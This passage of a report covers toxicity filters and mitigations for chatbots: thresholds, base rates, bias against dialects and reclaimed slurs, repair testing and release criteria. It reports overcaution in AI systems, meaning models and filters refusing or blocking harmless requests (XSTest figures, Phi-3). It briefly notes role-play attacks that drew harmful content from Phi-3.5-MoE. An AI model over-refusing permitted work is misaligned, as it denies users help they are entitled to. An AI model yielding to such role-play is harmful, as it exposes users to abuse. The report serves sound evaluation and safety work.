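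An input filter can stop a jailbreak early, which saves the computation needed to generate a reply. But an input filter alone is a poor way to control toxic outputs, because it can miss polite questions that get abusive answers and block hateful messages that would have got civil ones. Input and output filters may also need different settings. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a downloadable filter, used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in its tests.

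Output filters are awkward for chatbots that display a reply word by word. The product has to either withhold the text until the check is finished or check it in pieces and risk showing the start of an insult.

When the output filter flags a reply, the deployer's software can:

- block it and show a standard refusal;
- generate another reply and check that one;
- replace it with a prepared message, or with an answer to the harmless part of the request;
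- show it behind a warning, which may suit a history tutor that quotes a slur but not a bank;
- send it to a person, who decides.

Regenerating flagged replies can let more abuse through than blocking them. Suppose a prompt leads the model to produce abuse half the time, and the filter catches 90 per cent of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the software blocks flagged replies, 5 per cent of these requests end in visible abuse (0.5 × 0.1). If it keeps regenerating until a reply passes, the share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 9 per cent, because each new attempt can produce a toxic reply that the filter misses. Allowing one retry and then refusing limits this increase.

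Human review is expensive, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes a cheaper arrangement in which people review only content that scores close to the threshold. Reviewers can check content that can wait, such as a picture for a public gallery, but they can't approve every line of a live chat.

### Blocklists, classifiers and language models

A blocklist takes almost no time to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a reply. But Dan and colleagues note that blocklists fail on paraphrases, disguised spellings and dialect, and can't distinguish a quotation from an attack. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for training data with three newer filters for chatbots, and found that the word list Hatebase agreed only weakly with each of the newer ones. A blocklist still makes sense for the few words that should never appear in a particular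 product.

Small classifiers are fast too. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found that two of them took 0.04 and 0.08 seconds per prompt. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells filters and included its own in the comparison. A classifier learns what counts as toxic from its training examples, so a deployer that wants a different definition has to retrain it.

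A language model can instead judge content against a written policy, which the deployer can revise as quickly as a system prompt. The four general chatbots that Kumar and colleagues tried in this role took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds with a short policy, and 1.8 to 8.9 seconds when told to reason step by step. The reasoning also lowered all four chatbots' scores on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Those chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that general chatbots often refuse to judge harmful text.

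Developers therefore also train smaller language models as filters, and these have nearly closed the gap in speed. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia filter with 4 billion parameters that applies a written policy in about 0.03 seconds on one H100 chip. The filter can also generate an explanation before giving its decision, but that takes longer and doesn't reliably improve accuracy. With explanations, its F1 score (defined below) rose from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game and fell from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film.

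Some filters of this kind can't follow a deployer's own rules. A table in *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as having no support for custom risk categories. The distinction isn't strict, though, because researchers have changed ShieldGemma's scores by editing the policy text it takes as input.

### What recent tests found

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, offer one of the broadest recent comparisons of filters. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, used language models to write requests and responses that break or respect those rules in 13 language settings, and tested 11 existing filters along with their own, BabelGuard. They also ran the filters on older benchmarks. Of these, RTP-LX, which extends RealToxicityPrompts to 28 languages, comes closest to testing for toxicity as this report uses the term.

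The table gives results for seven of the filters. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful), and its best score is 1.

| Filter | F1 on RTP-LX | Recall, simple rule-breaking requests | False positive rate, similar harmless requests | Recall, borderline responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.57 | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.79 | 44% | 6% | 3% |
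| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.97 | 59% | 16% | 9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.96 | 67% | 22% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.80 | 94% | 27% | 44% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.76 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 0.95 | 99% | 6% | 49% |

OpenAI's free moderation service did reasonably well on toxic prompts but caught almost none of the rule-breaking requests, largely because it is designed to detect abuse and many of the rules concern obligations of AI companies that have little to do with abuse. The comparison also favours gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard, which received the relevant rule with every item. BabelGuard had also been trained on requests generated by the same process as the test requests.

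The last column matters most for output filters. It covers responses that Zhao and colleagues built to look professional while breaking a rule, and even the best filter missed half of them. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 3 per cent of these violating responses, but 13 per cent of the acceptable ones. A filter that works well on obvious abuse may therefore catch little of the polite content that demeans a group.

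An F1 score alone can hide a large difference in over-blocking. *Exstill* (2026) reports F1 scores within one percentage point of each other for its own filter and Qwen3Guard 4B, but its filter flagged 9.8 per cent of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. Testing only on harmless content is just as misleading, because a filter that never blocked anything would get a perfect score. In Kuamr and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's Azure service scored 1.000 on harmless look-alike prompts but 0.010 on one set of attacks.

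Filters vary in how well they work in languages other than English. On the LinguaSafe benchmark, Singh and colleagues found that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 dropped from an F1 score of 0.71 in English to 0.53 in Thai, while Qwen3Guard dropped only from 0.76 to 0.74.

Filters also differ in speed. On one A100 chip, Zhao and colleagues measured averages of 0.02 seconds per item for a small filter called DuoGuard, 0.28 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.77 for PolyGuard-Qwen. Checking both the input and the output with PolyGuard-Qwen would add about 1.5 seconds to every reply.

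### Filtering images

A product that handles pictures may need to check the prompt, any picture the user uploads, and the picture or text it generates. Checking each separately isn't always enough. A family photograph and the caption "Time to take out the rubbish" are each harmless, but together they can make a racist meme.

The Nvidia filter reads text and a picture together. On two sets of harmful requests whose meaning depends on both, its F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.71. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.65 and 0.61, and OpenAI's omni-moderation scored 0.22 on each. The Nvidia filter took 0.08 seconds per check, and Llama Guard 4 took 0.12.

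How often a filter over-blocks depends on the kind of image. The Nvidia filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of educational diagrams, 3 per cent of exam questions with images and 6 per cent of scanned documents. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent of the scanned documents. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because documents resemble private information. A bank whose customers upload many forms would probably prefer Llama Guard 4 for that task, despite its weaker overall scores.

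Image generators are harder to filter. An innocent prompt can produce a sexually degrading picture of a real person, so checking the prompt can't replace checking the picture. The Nvidia filter accepts one picture from the user, but its format has no place for a picture made by the model. A deployer could submit the generated picture as though a user had uploaded it, but 99 per cent of the filter's human-labelled training images were real photographs or text on a plain background, so its accuracy on generated pictures would need a separate test.

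### Why most blocked replies can be harmless

Suppose a product gives 1,000,000 responses a day, of which 0.1 per cent are toxic. Its output filter catches 90 per cent of the toxic responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Shown | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter cuts the toxicity rate among displayed responses from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. But only 900 of the 10,890 responses it blocks, or about 8 per cent, are toxic. As in toxicity testing, most flagged responses are false alarms when toxicity is rare.

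On a test set in which half the items are toxic, 99 per cent of the same filter's flags would be correct. Expecting similar precision in real use is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a study of how well language models predict unethical behaviour, tries to avoid this by calculating precision as if 8 per cent of cases were bad. At that rate, 89 per cent of the example filter's flags would be correct. A deployer therefore has to estimate how common toxicity is in its own product before it can interpret a published precision figure.

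Better recall would hardly help with over-blocking. If the filter caught 99 per cent of toxic responses, only 9 per cent of the blocked ones would be toxic. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise that share to 47 per cent. Making the model less toxic lowers the share, because the filter has fewer toxic responses to catch.

If human reviewers spent 30 seconds on each blocked response, checking the day's total would take about 91 hours, or more than 11 eight-hour shifts.

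This calculation should use the false positive rate on the product's own traffic, not the benchmark rates in the previous table. At gpt-oss-safeguard's benchmark rate of 27 per cent, a filter would block about 270,000 harmless responses a day, but Zhao and colleagues made their harmless requests by slightly altering harmful ones, and few of a bank's customers write anything that similar to a harmful request. A deployer can measure the rate on its own traffic by running the filter for a while without blocking anything and having people check a sample of what it would have blocked.

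### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless content. One practitioner Harvey and colleagues interviewed described getting a number from a measuring tool and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" If the score is calibrated, the deployer can decide by weighing the harm of missing abuse against the harm of blocking harmless content.

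A score is calibrated if, among responses that score p, a share p really are toxic. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless response and C_fn the cost of showing a toxic one. For a response with score p:

- blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because it is harmless with probability 1 − p;
- showing it has an expected cost of p × C_fn.

Blocking is at least as good when p × C_fn ≥ (1 − p) × C_fp. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C_fn + C_fp) ≥ C_fp, so the rule is to block when

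p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If the developer of a storytelling app for young children considers a missed insult 49 times as bad as a wrongly blocked story, the threshold for blocking is 1 / (1 + 49), or 0.02. Professional moderators who use a tool that summarises reported posts expect to read abuse, and a blocked summary may leave a real threat unexamined. If wrongly blocking a summary is four times as bad as showing an unnecessarily toxic one, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The app should therefore block a response that scores 0.1, while the tool should show it.

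By the same reasoning, the filter with 8 per cent precision described above is worth having in the children's app but harmful in the moderation tool, even at the same threshold. In the children's app, its 9,990 false alarms would lose 9,990 units and its 900 correct blocks would save 44,100. In the moderation tool, the false alarms would lose 39,960 units and the correct blocks would save only 900.

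Adding a third option, such as human review, divides the scores into three ranges. Suppose a review is half as bad as losing a harmless story, and the reviewer is always right. For the children's app, review is better than showing a story once p exceeds 0.5 / 49, or about 0.01, and better than blocking it as long as p is below 0.5. The app would then show stories below 0.01, send those between 0.01 and 0.5 to a reviewer and block the rest. This only works if the child can wait, and real reviewers make mistakes.

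Getting a calibrated score is harder than doing the arithmetic. Perspective API's scores, for example, overstate the probability of toxicity wherever toxicity is rare. ShieldGemma derives its score from the probabilities it gives to the words "Yes" and "No", which also need not match real frequencies. The deployer can correct for this by labelling a sample of responses in each range of scores. If only three in 100 responses that score 0.9 are toxic, the deployer would use 0.03 in the formula.

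A filter can miss much of the toxic text it could otherwise catch when its default threshold is too high. In their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API missed 75 per cent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet a hateful text scored higher than a harmless one 83 per cent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Some deployers can't lower the threshold. According to *Poly-Guard* (2025), many commercial filters, including those from Azure and Amazon Bedrock, return a decision without an explicit score.

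### Whose speech filters block

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. If a dialect accounts for 5 per cent of a product's traffic, a filter could wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless text in that dialect and about 0.5 per cent of everyone else's, and its overall false positive rate would be 1 per cent. Half of all false alarms would then affect speakers of the dialect.

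Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that the detoxification methods of the time made language models worse at handling African-American English and mentions of minority groups, because the methods picked up misleading associations in toxicity datasets. Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flag text resembling African-American English, even when it doesn't mention race.

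In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited moderation services with about five million queries covering eight groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. When the researchers swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, using "gay" instead of a term for the dominant group raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. The services also often wrongly flagged plain descriptions of a group and replies that challenged hate speech.

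The same services also missed much of the hate speech that avoided slurs and group names, particularly when it targeted LGBTQIA+ or disabled people. A filter that relies on group names can block someone who says "I'm gay and my neighbours bully me" and still pass a carefully worded insult about gay people. The services may have changed since 2024, but a new filter needs to be tested for both errors.

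Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder for filters to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective API on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. For the three slurs combined, the systems' answers had low agreement with the communities' majority view. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two of the set-ups were right more often than if they had always answered "reclaimed".

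WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so social media posts are not a fair test of its main job, but companies do reuse filters this way. Llama Guard 3 usually classified the posts it flagged as "hate", even though its written definition of hate covers only content that demeans or dehumanises people. A filter's published policy is therefore a poor guide to what it will block.

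### What might reduce over-blocking

The most obvious remedy is to write the missing context into the policy. Zhao and colleagues supplied an early version of BabelGuard with rules it had never trained on, and its average F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.75. Recall improved and false positives fell at the same time, which moving a threshold can't achieve.

The results for reclaimed slurs are less encouraging. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and told the models to assume that the post's author belonged to the community. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 came closer to the communities' judgements, but Llama 3 and an older model, WildChat, moved further away. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after they added a sentence allowing reclaimed language. They attribute this gain to lower scores for all posts, which would also let more real abuse through. But the average score fell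 more for reclaimed posts (by 0.13) than for derogatory ones (0.06), so the sentence may have helped the model tell them apart a little.

A written rule seems to work better when the text alone shows whether someone has broken it. For speech that depends on a community's habits, Chance and Chang recommend human review and suggest that communities help write the policy, but they tested neither idea. Reviewers would need to know the community, and even its members disagreed about some of the posts.

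A chatbot can also give a partial answer instead of refusing. If a user asks for an insulting speech about a colleague, the chatbot could write a firm complaint about the colleague's work. Zhao and colleagues' safe responses took this form, starting to engage with a forbidden request and then turning to an acceptable alternative. Most of the filters flagged almost none of these responses, so partial answers can usually pass an output filter. Each deployer can test whether users prefer partial answers to refusals by comparing complaints and abandoned conversations under both.

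Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they work less well for chatbots than for posts, because people know what they posted, while a chatbot user never sees the blocked reply and can only argue that the request was reasonable. Appeals also undercount errors, because many people give up without complaining. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw. A deployer that relies on appeals should therefore also check a random sample of blocked replies, including some from each dialect and language it serves.

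## How test results guide the choice of mitigation

A failed toxicity test shows that a system needs work, but not which kind of mitigation would help. The team first confirms that the failure is real, groups it with similar failures and looks for their cause. It then chooses a mitigation that suits the cause, retests the system on prompts not used in the repair, and checks that harmless requests still get useful answers. If the system fails either check, the team reconsiders the cause.

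### Confirming and grouping failures

Suppose a bank runs its chatbot through 2,000 test conversations and a toxicity classifier flags 60 replies. Staff read all 60 and find that 22 are harmless, most of them quoting a customer's complaint about an insult. The classifier flagged these 22 by mistake, and changing the chatbot to avoid such replies would make it worse at handling complaints.

The staff then rerun the other 38 conversations with the same model version, instructions and settings. A failure that recurs is easier to investigate, but one that doesn't recur may still be a real problem. If a conversation produces abuse 2 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of 50 reruns will produce any.

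When the staff compare the 38 failures, they find three groups. In 25 conversations, the customer swore and the chatbot swore back. In nine, it belittled customers who had asked about anything from mortgages to lost cards. In the remaining four, it used ethnic slurs when customers asked about sending money abroad. The overall toxicity rate of 1.9 per cent does not show these differences. Group size is also a poor guide to urgency, since the four conversations with slurs could easily do more harm than the 25 with swearing.

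### Finding the cause

A team can sensibly start by checking what changed before the failures began. Fine-tuning for a new task is a likely cause. In experiments reported in *HyperSafe* (2026), which presents a way to restore safety after fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5 per cent to 19–31 per cent. If the older version of a model passes the test that the new one fails, the change between them is probably the cause.

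If nothing has changed, the team can remove parts of the input and see when the abuse stops, as xAI did with Grok's instructions. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, automate this search. A counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to an input that would have changed the result. Because a language model's replies vary from run to run, the method looks for changes in how often they are toxic:

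1. The model answers the prompt 100 times, and a classifier counts the toxic replies.
2. The software replaces one word of the prompt with underscores and generates another 100 replies. It does this for every word in turn.
3. If hiding a word brings the share of toxic replies below a chosen threshold, such as 5 per cent, that word counts as an explanation.
4. If the software needs more explanations, it tries hiding several words at once, starting with the smallest combinations.

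Goethals and colleagues tried this on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with two open models. Most prompts never led to toxic output, so they analysed the ones that most often did. One was a sentence about a news site's call to fly the Confederate flag with pride. The small model OLMo continued it with toxic text 6 times in 100, and hiding "Confederate" lowered that to zero. Llama 3.1 8B did so 9 times in 100, and hiding the sentence's first word, "Under", lowered that to zero.

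The word "Under" seems unlikely to cause toxicity in any useful sense. Hiding it may just have made the sentence look less like a news report. Chance can also produce false explanations. Suppose a prompt's true toxicity rate is 6 per cent and hiding a word has no effect. Another 100 replies would still contain fewer than five toxic ones about 28 per cent of the time, and the method would then return that word as an explanation. A team should therefore retest any promising result with a larger, fresh batch of replies before rewriting a prompt.

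The evidence that these explanations lead to better repairs is also mixed. In an experiment on political slant, substituting synonyms for 20 of the words the method identified lowered the share of right-leaning articles from 50 to 31 per cent. In another, on gloomy stories, rewording the identified sentences lowered the negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but rewording random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Goethals and colleagues did not test a repair for toxicity.

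The search requires many more replies as prompts get longer. A 20-word prompt needs 2,000 replies to test each word separately and another 19,000 to test every pair. For a long system prompt, it makes more sense to hide whole sentences or instructions. If hiding them makes no difference, that suggests the problem lies in the model rather than in the wording of the prompt.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

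| What the team finds | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stop when it removes one instruction | A faulty system prompt | Rewrite or delete the instruction |
| Failures follow certain retrieved posts or documents | Abusive source material | Filter the source or stop using it |
| Failures began after fine-tuning | Damage to earlier safety training | Restore the old version or repeat the safety training |
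| Failures occur across many topics and wordings | A general tendency of the model | Fine-tune the model or replace it |
| Failures fall into one narrow, severe category | A specific gap in the model's training | Add a filter for that category |
| Failures in one feature survive every repair | The feature itself invites abuse | Remove or restrict the feature |

The bank finds a line in its system prompt instructing the chatbot to match the customer's tone, which explains the 25 exchanges of swearing. Changing that line takes minutes. The belittling replies have no topic or phrase in common, so fine-tuning suits them better than a growing list of instructions. If the bank rents a closed model and can't fine-tune it, it may have to switch models. A filter is a good choice for the slurs because a bank's chatbot almost never has a legitimate reason to use a slur, so even a very strict filter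 would block few useful replies.

Removing a feature, or part of it, is the right choice when abuse is hard to separate from the intended use. Suppose an entertainment app offers to "roast" a user's friend from a photograph. A filter strict enough to stop humiliating remarks about the friend's body might also block most of the jokes, and fine-tuning could have the same effect. The developer could instead stop accepting photographs of other people and let users request roasts only of themselves.

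These remedies also take different amounts of time, so a team may use one while it prepares another. The bank could filter belittling replies today and loosen the filter once a fine-tuned model has passed its tests. A quick repair can leave the underlying weakness in place. Deleting the instruction to match the customer's tone stops the observed swearing, but a model that swears so readily may do it again in response to other triggers. The bank should test the new prompt against those too.

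### Checking the repair

Rerunning the prompts that failed is a poor test of a repair. If each prompt produces abuse 20 per cent of the time, about 80 per cent of them would pass a single rerun even if the team had changed nothing. A repair may also work only for the exact wordings the team studied. A better test is to set aside some failures from each group before looking for the cause, write new prompts of the same kind, and run both the old and the repaired system on all of these prompts.

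The bank would need about 2,300 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the toxicity rate from 2 to 1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could use fewer if it focused on one group of failures with a much higher rate, but the result would apply only to that group.

The old failures are still useful as a quick check after later changes. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose organisation wanted "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Such a list can catch the return of an old fault, but it is much too short to estimate a toxicity rate.

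The retest should also include harmless requests, because safety training often makes models refuse some of them. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that safety fine-tuning can block over 95 per cent of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also make the model refuse harmless ones. The most informative harmless requests resemble the prompts that caused failures, so the bank should include messages from customers who swear but have an ordinary question about their account. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, also recommend separate results for each group of users.

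People need to read some of the rewritten answers, because removing the abuse from an answer can also remove its substance. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested a small model that rewrites harmful answers in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*. They asked 57 employees of a multinational company to compare the originals with the rewrites. Participants chose the rewrite 67 per cent of the time overall and 88 per cent when judging fairness, but only 51 per cent when judging whether it had kept the original meaning.

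Each criterion had only three examples, and the results varied widely between them. When judging how well the rewrite removed harm, 98 per cent of participants chose it in an example about moral values, but 9 per cent did in one about patriotism. In interviews, participants said they preferred the original when the rewrite avoided the question. Many wanted the model to change only the harmful part of an answer.

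### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

Microsoft documented a loop of this kind in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), which covers a family of models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. In each round of the "break-fix" cycle, the developers assembled safety examples, fine-tuned the models on them, ran automated tests and sent the best versions to a separate red team. They then prepared more training examples based on the weaknesses found.

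After several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content, on average, in response to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft doesn't state whether it kept those prompts out of training. Some of the new training examples came from the red team's feedback, so the test may partly have measured how well the models handled attacks they had been trained on.

Microsoft also ran XSTest, which has 200 prompts that most models should refuse and 250 that they should answer.

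| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft describes this as a familiar trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. The table broadly fits that pattern, but Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones. A team whose model refuses more harmless prompts after a repair should therefore try to reduce those refusals before accepting them as necessary for safety.

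The remaining failures also varied by task. When a simulated user asked the finished models to continue harmful content, 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of the outputs reached at least level 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 7, compared with 10 to 11 per cent when the user asked for a summary of harmful content. Whether a faithful summary of something hateful is a failure depends on the product, since a tool for moderators might need to produce one.

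The cycle did not permanently fix the problem either. Later in 2024, the red team tested a newer model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests for harmful content in all four languages, but testers could still get sexual and violent content from it through role-play over several turns.

### Combining mitigations

Developers and deployers often use several mitigations together, and separate tests of each don't show how well the combination works. Suppose a product produces 5,000 toxic outputs a day. Fine-tuning alone would remove 80 per cent of them, leaving 1,000, and a filter alone would catch 90 per cent, leaving 500. If the two fail independently, the filter catches 90 per cent of the 1,000 outputs that survive fine-tuning, and 100 remain. But if every output the filter misses also survives fine-tuning, 500 remain, and the combination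 works no better than the filter alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers both cases and everything between them. If p₁ is the share of toxic cases that get past one safeguard and p₂ is the share that get past the other, the share that get past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.1, so the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the share is 0.056, or 280 outputs a day. The highest possible correlation for these two rates is about 0.67, which gives the 500 outputs a day.

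Even 500 may be too low. The formula assumes that both safeguards are applied to the same cases, but a fine-tuned model writes new replies. If it has learned to replace crude insults with polite ones that the filter can't detect, most of the 1,000 toxic outputs left after fine-tuning could reach users.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on two open models from 2023, using automated attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the full stack than had been estimated from separate tests. The estimated rate of wrongly refused harmless requests was also too low, at 60 per cent compared with a measured 83 per cent. Refusals accumulate because any one safeguard can block a request.

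Safeguards fail together partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the protection. This explained much of the correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed found. They studied deliberate attacks, so their figures may not apply when ordinary users come across abuse, but difficult cases probably cause problems for several mitigations in that setting too.

Other combinations work well. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried three ways to make it less toxic. They removed training documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold, filtered the model's outputs with a different classifier, and steered its generation with PPLM. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs was toxic, according to Perspective API. The training-data filter in the table is the strictest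 they tried and kept 22 per cent of the documents.

| Mitigation | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training-data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

The two filters together did far better than either alone. Adding PPLM made no difference on this measure, though the researchers tested it on fewer prompts because it is slow. A deployer can make a similar comparison by running the same prompts through its product with no mitigation, with each mitigation alone, and with all of them together. It would then know the rate of toxic outputs that remains, and could drop any mitigation whose benefit is too small to justify the refusals or delay it adds.

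### When the same classifier guides and judges a repair

This experiment used Perspective API both to choose the training documents and to score the results, which can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies. Forty contain crude insults, which the classifier flags, and ten contain polite insults, which it misses. The classifier also wrongly flags ten harmless replies that mention gay people. If a repair removes everything the classifier flags, the measured toxicity rate falls from 5 per cent to zero, but the ten polite insults remain and the model has stopped mentioning gay people. A repair that only turned the crude insults into polite ones would lower the measured rate from 5 to 1 per cent without making the model any less toxic.

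Real mitigations have milder versions of this problem. For example, IF-Guide's benefit looked much smaller when Coalson and colleagues scored the outputs with a second classifier.

Welbl and colleagues checked their classifier scores by having at least three people rate each of 300 outputs from each version of the model. The raters found that the mitigations did reduce toxicity, and versions with lower classifier scores generally had lower human ratings. But the two measures disagreed on outputs that still scored above 0.75. The average classifier score for these outputs stayed at around 0.85 however strong the mitigation, while the average human rating fell almost to zero, so most of the outputs the classifier still flagged as toxic were false alarms.

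Many of the outputs with high toxicity scores mentioned a minority group. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30 per cent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". If the developers had kept working to lower the score, they would have been training the model to avoid the subject.

The strict filter had already made the model worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups. The researchers measured this by how well each version predicted existing text. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards, it did worse on both, and the drop was larger for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. Predictions of tweets also worsened more for African-American English than for the English typical of white Americans,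 although the model had been worse at predicting African-American English to begin with.

This measure can miss serious bias in an output filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs, it can't raise the average prediction error per token by more than −ln(ε)/n, where n is the text's length in tokens. For a filter that accepts a quarter of all 50-token outputs, the limit is 0.028, compared with the model's normal error of about 2.4. A filter that blocked every mention of women could stay within that limit. A team therefore has to check directly whether its product still answers questions about each group.

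The experiment used one English-language model from 2021, so the size of these effects may be different today, but its method of checking is still good. The researchers gave raters extra high-scoring outputs, because a random sample would have contained very few, and then weighted the results to correct for this. A team that does the same should also include plenty of low-scoring outputs, since these include the abuse that its classifier misses.

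### How the available remedies affect what gets tested

The mitigations that a team already has can also determine what it tests. The best evidence comes from Harvey and colleagues, who interviewed 12 practitioners, most of them at large technology companies or AI start-ups. They asked why the practitioners did or didn't use public datasets, benchmarks, classifiers and other tools for measuring representational harms. They started from seven requirements for a useful tool.

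| Requirement | What it means | How practitioners treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The tool measures what people think it measures | Rejected tools that lacked it |
| Specificity | It fits the system, its uses and its setting | Rejected tools that lacked it |
| Interpretability | People can understand the results | Usually considered it later |
| Actionability | People can act on the results | Usually considered it later |
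| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results, especially over time | Cared about it but rarely chose tools by it |
| Scalability | The tool can handle a growing workload | Mostly a problem when monitoring live products |
| Extensibility | People can adapt it to other systems and settings | Did not raise it explicitly |

All 12 had found public tools that they couldn't use, and no more than two of them used any one tool. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because the answers might have been in a model's training data. The low priority of reliability is worrying because if a tool changes between test and retest, as Perspective API did, comparing the results no longer reliably shows whether a repair worked.

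Toxicity scores were hard to interpret because they don't show when toxicity becomes unacceptable. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the makers of these tools publish typical scores for well-known datasets and explain the difference between a score of 0.3 and one of 0.8. A deployer could also create its own baseline. The bank, for example, could run the same test on replies its staff have written to customers.

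Whether teams know how to mitigate a harm can affect whether they test for it. Five of the 12 interviewees said they often gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't identify a clear way to mitigate it. One explained that "you only have so many hours in a week". *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on the interviews, adds that colleagues and managers sometimes saw no value in such measurements. Others saw no point in checking because they thought models with safety training were very unlikely to demean anyone.

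Twelve interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. Some participants declined to answer certain questions because of confidentiality agreements. People who had struggled with public tools may have been more willing to talk. All the interviews were in English, with people in North America or Europe. The researchers drew up the seven requirements beforehand and asked about each one, so it is not surprising that participants' concerns fitted the list.

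A busy team may understandably skip measuring a harm it has no remedy for, but this habit can sustain itself. Without measurements, the team has no evidence to justify spending money on a remedy, so it still has no reason to measure the harm. The reasoning also overlooks the option of removing or restricting a feature. A team that can't stop its image generator from demeaning a particular group can still stop it from generating pictures of real people, or delay the launch. Having people review a few hundred outputs would often show whether the problem is serious enough to consider these steps.

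## Setting release criteria, widening access and withdrawing a system

After the final retest, a team knows the residual rate of toxic outputs. Someone then has to decide whether to release the system, release it with limits, delay it or cancel it. The rate alone isn't enough to make that decision, because a rate that is acceptable for a moderation tool may be far too high for a children's app. To connect the rate to the decision, the team uses a release criterion, a condition it writes down before testing.

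### What a usable criterion contains

Suppose the bank wants to launch its chatbot in English, Spanish and Polish and expects it to write about 10,000 replies a day. Its managers decide that they could accept at most three toxic replies a day, or 30 per 100,000. Their criterion might look like this:

| Part | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Product version | The exact model version, system prompt, filters, thresholds and source documents that customers will get |
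| Harm | Replies that insult, threaten, harass or sexually degrade anyone, in the judgement of two members of staff |
| Users | Retail customers, with a separate result for each language |
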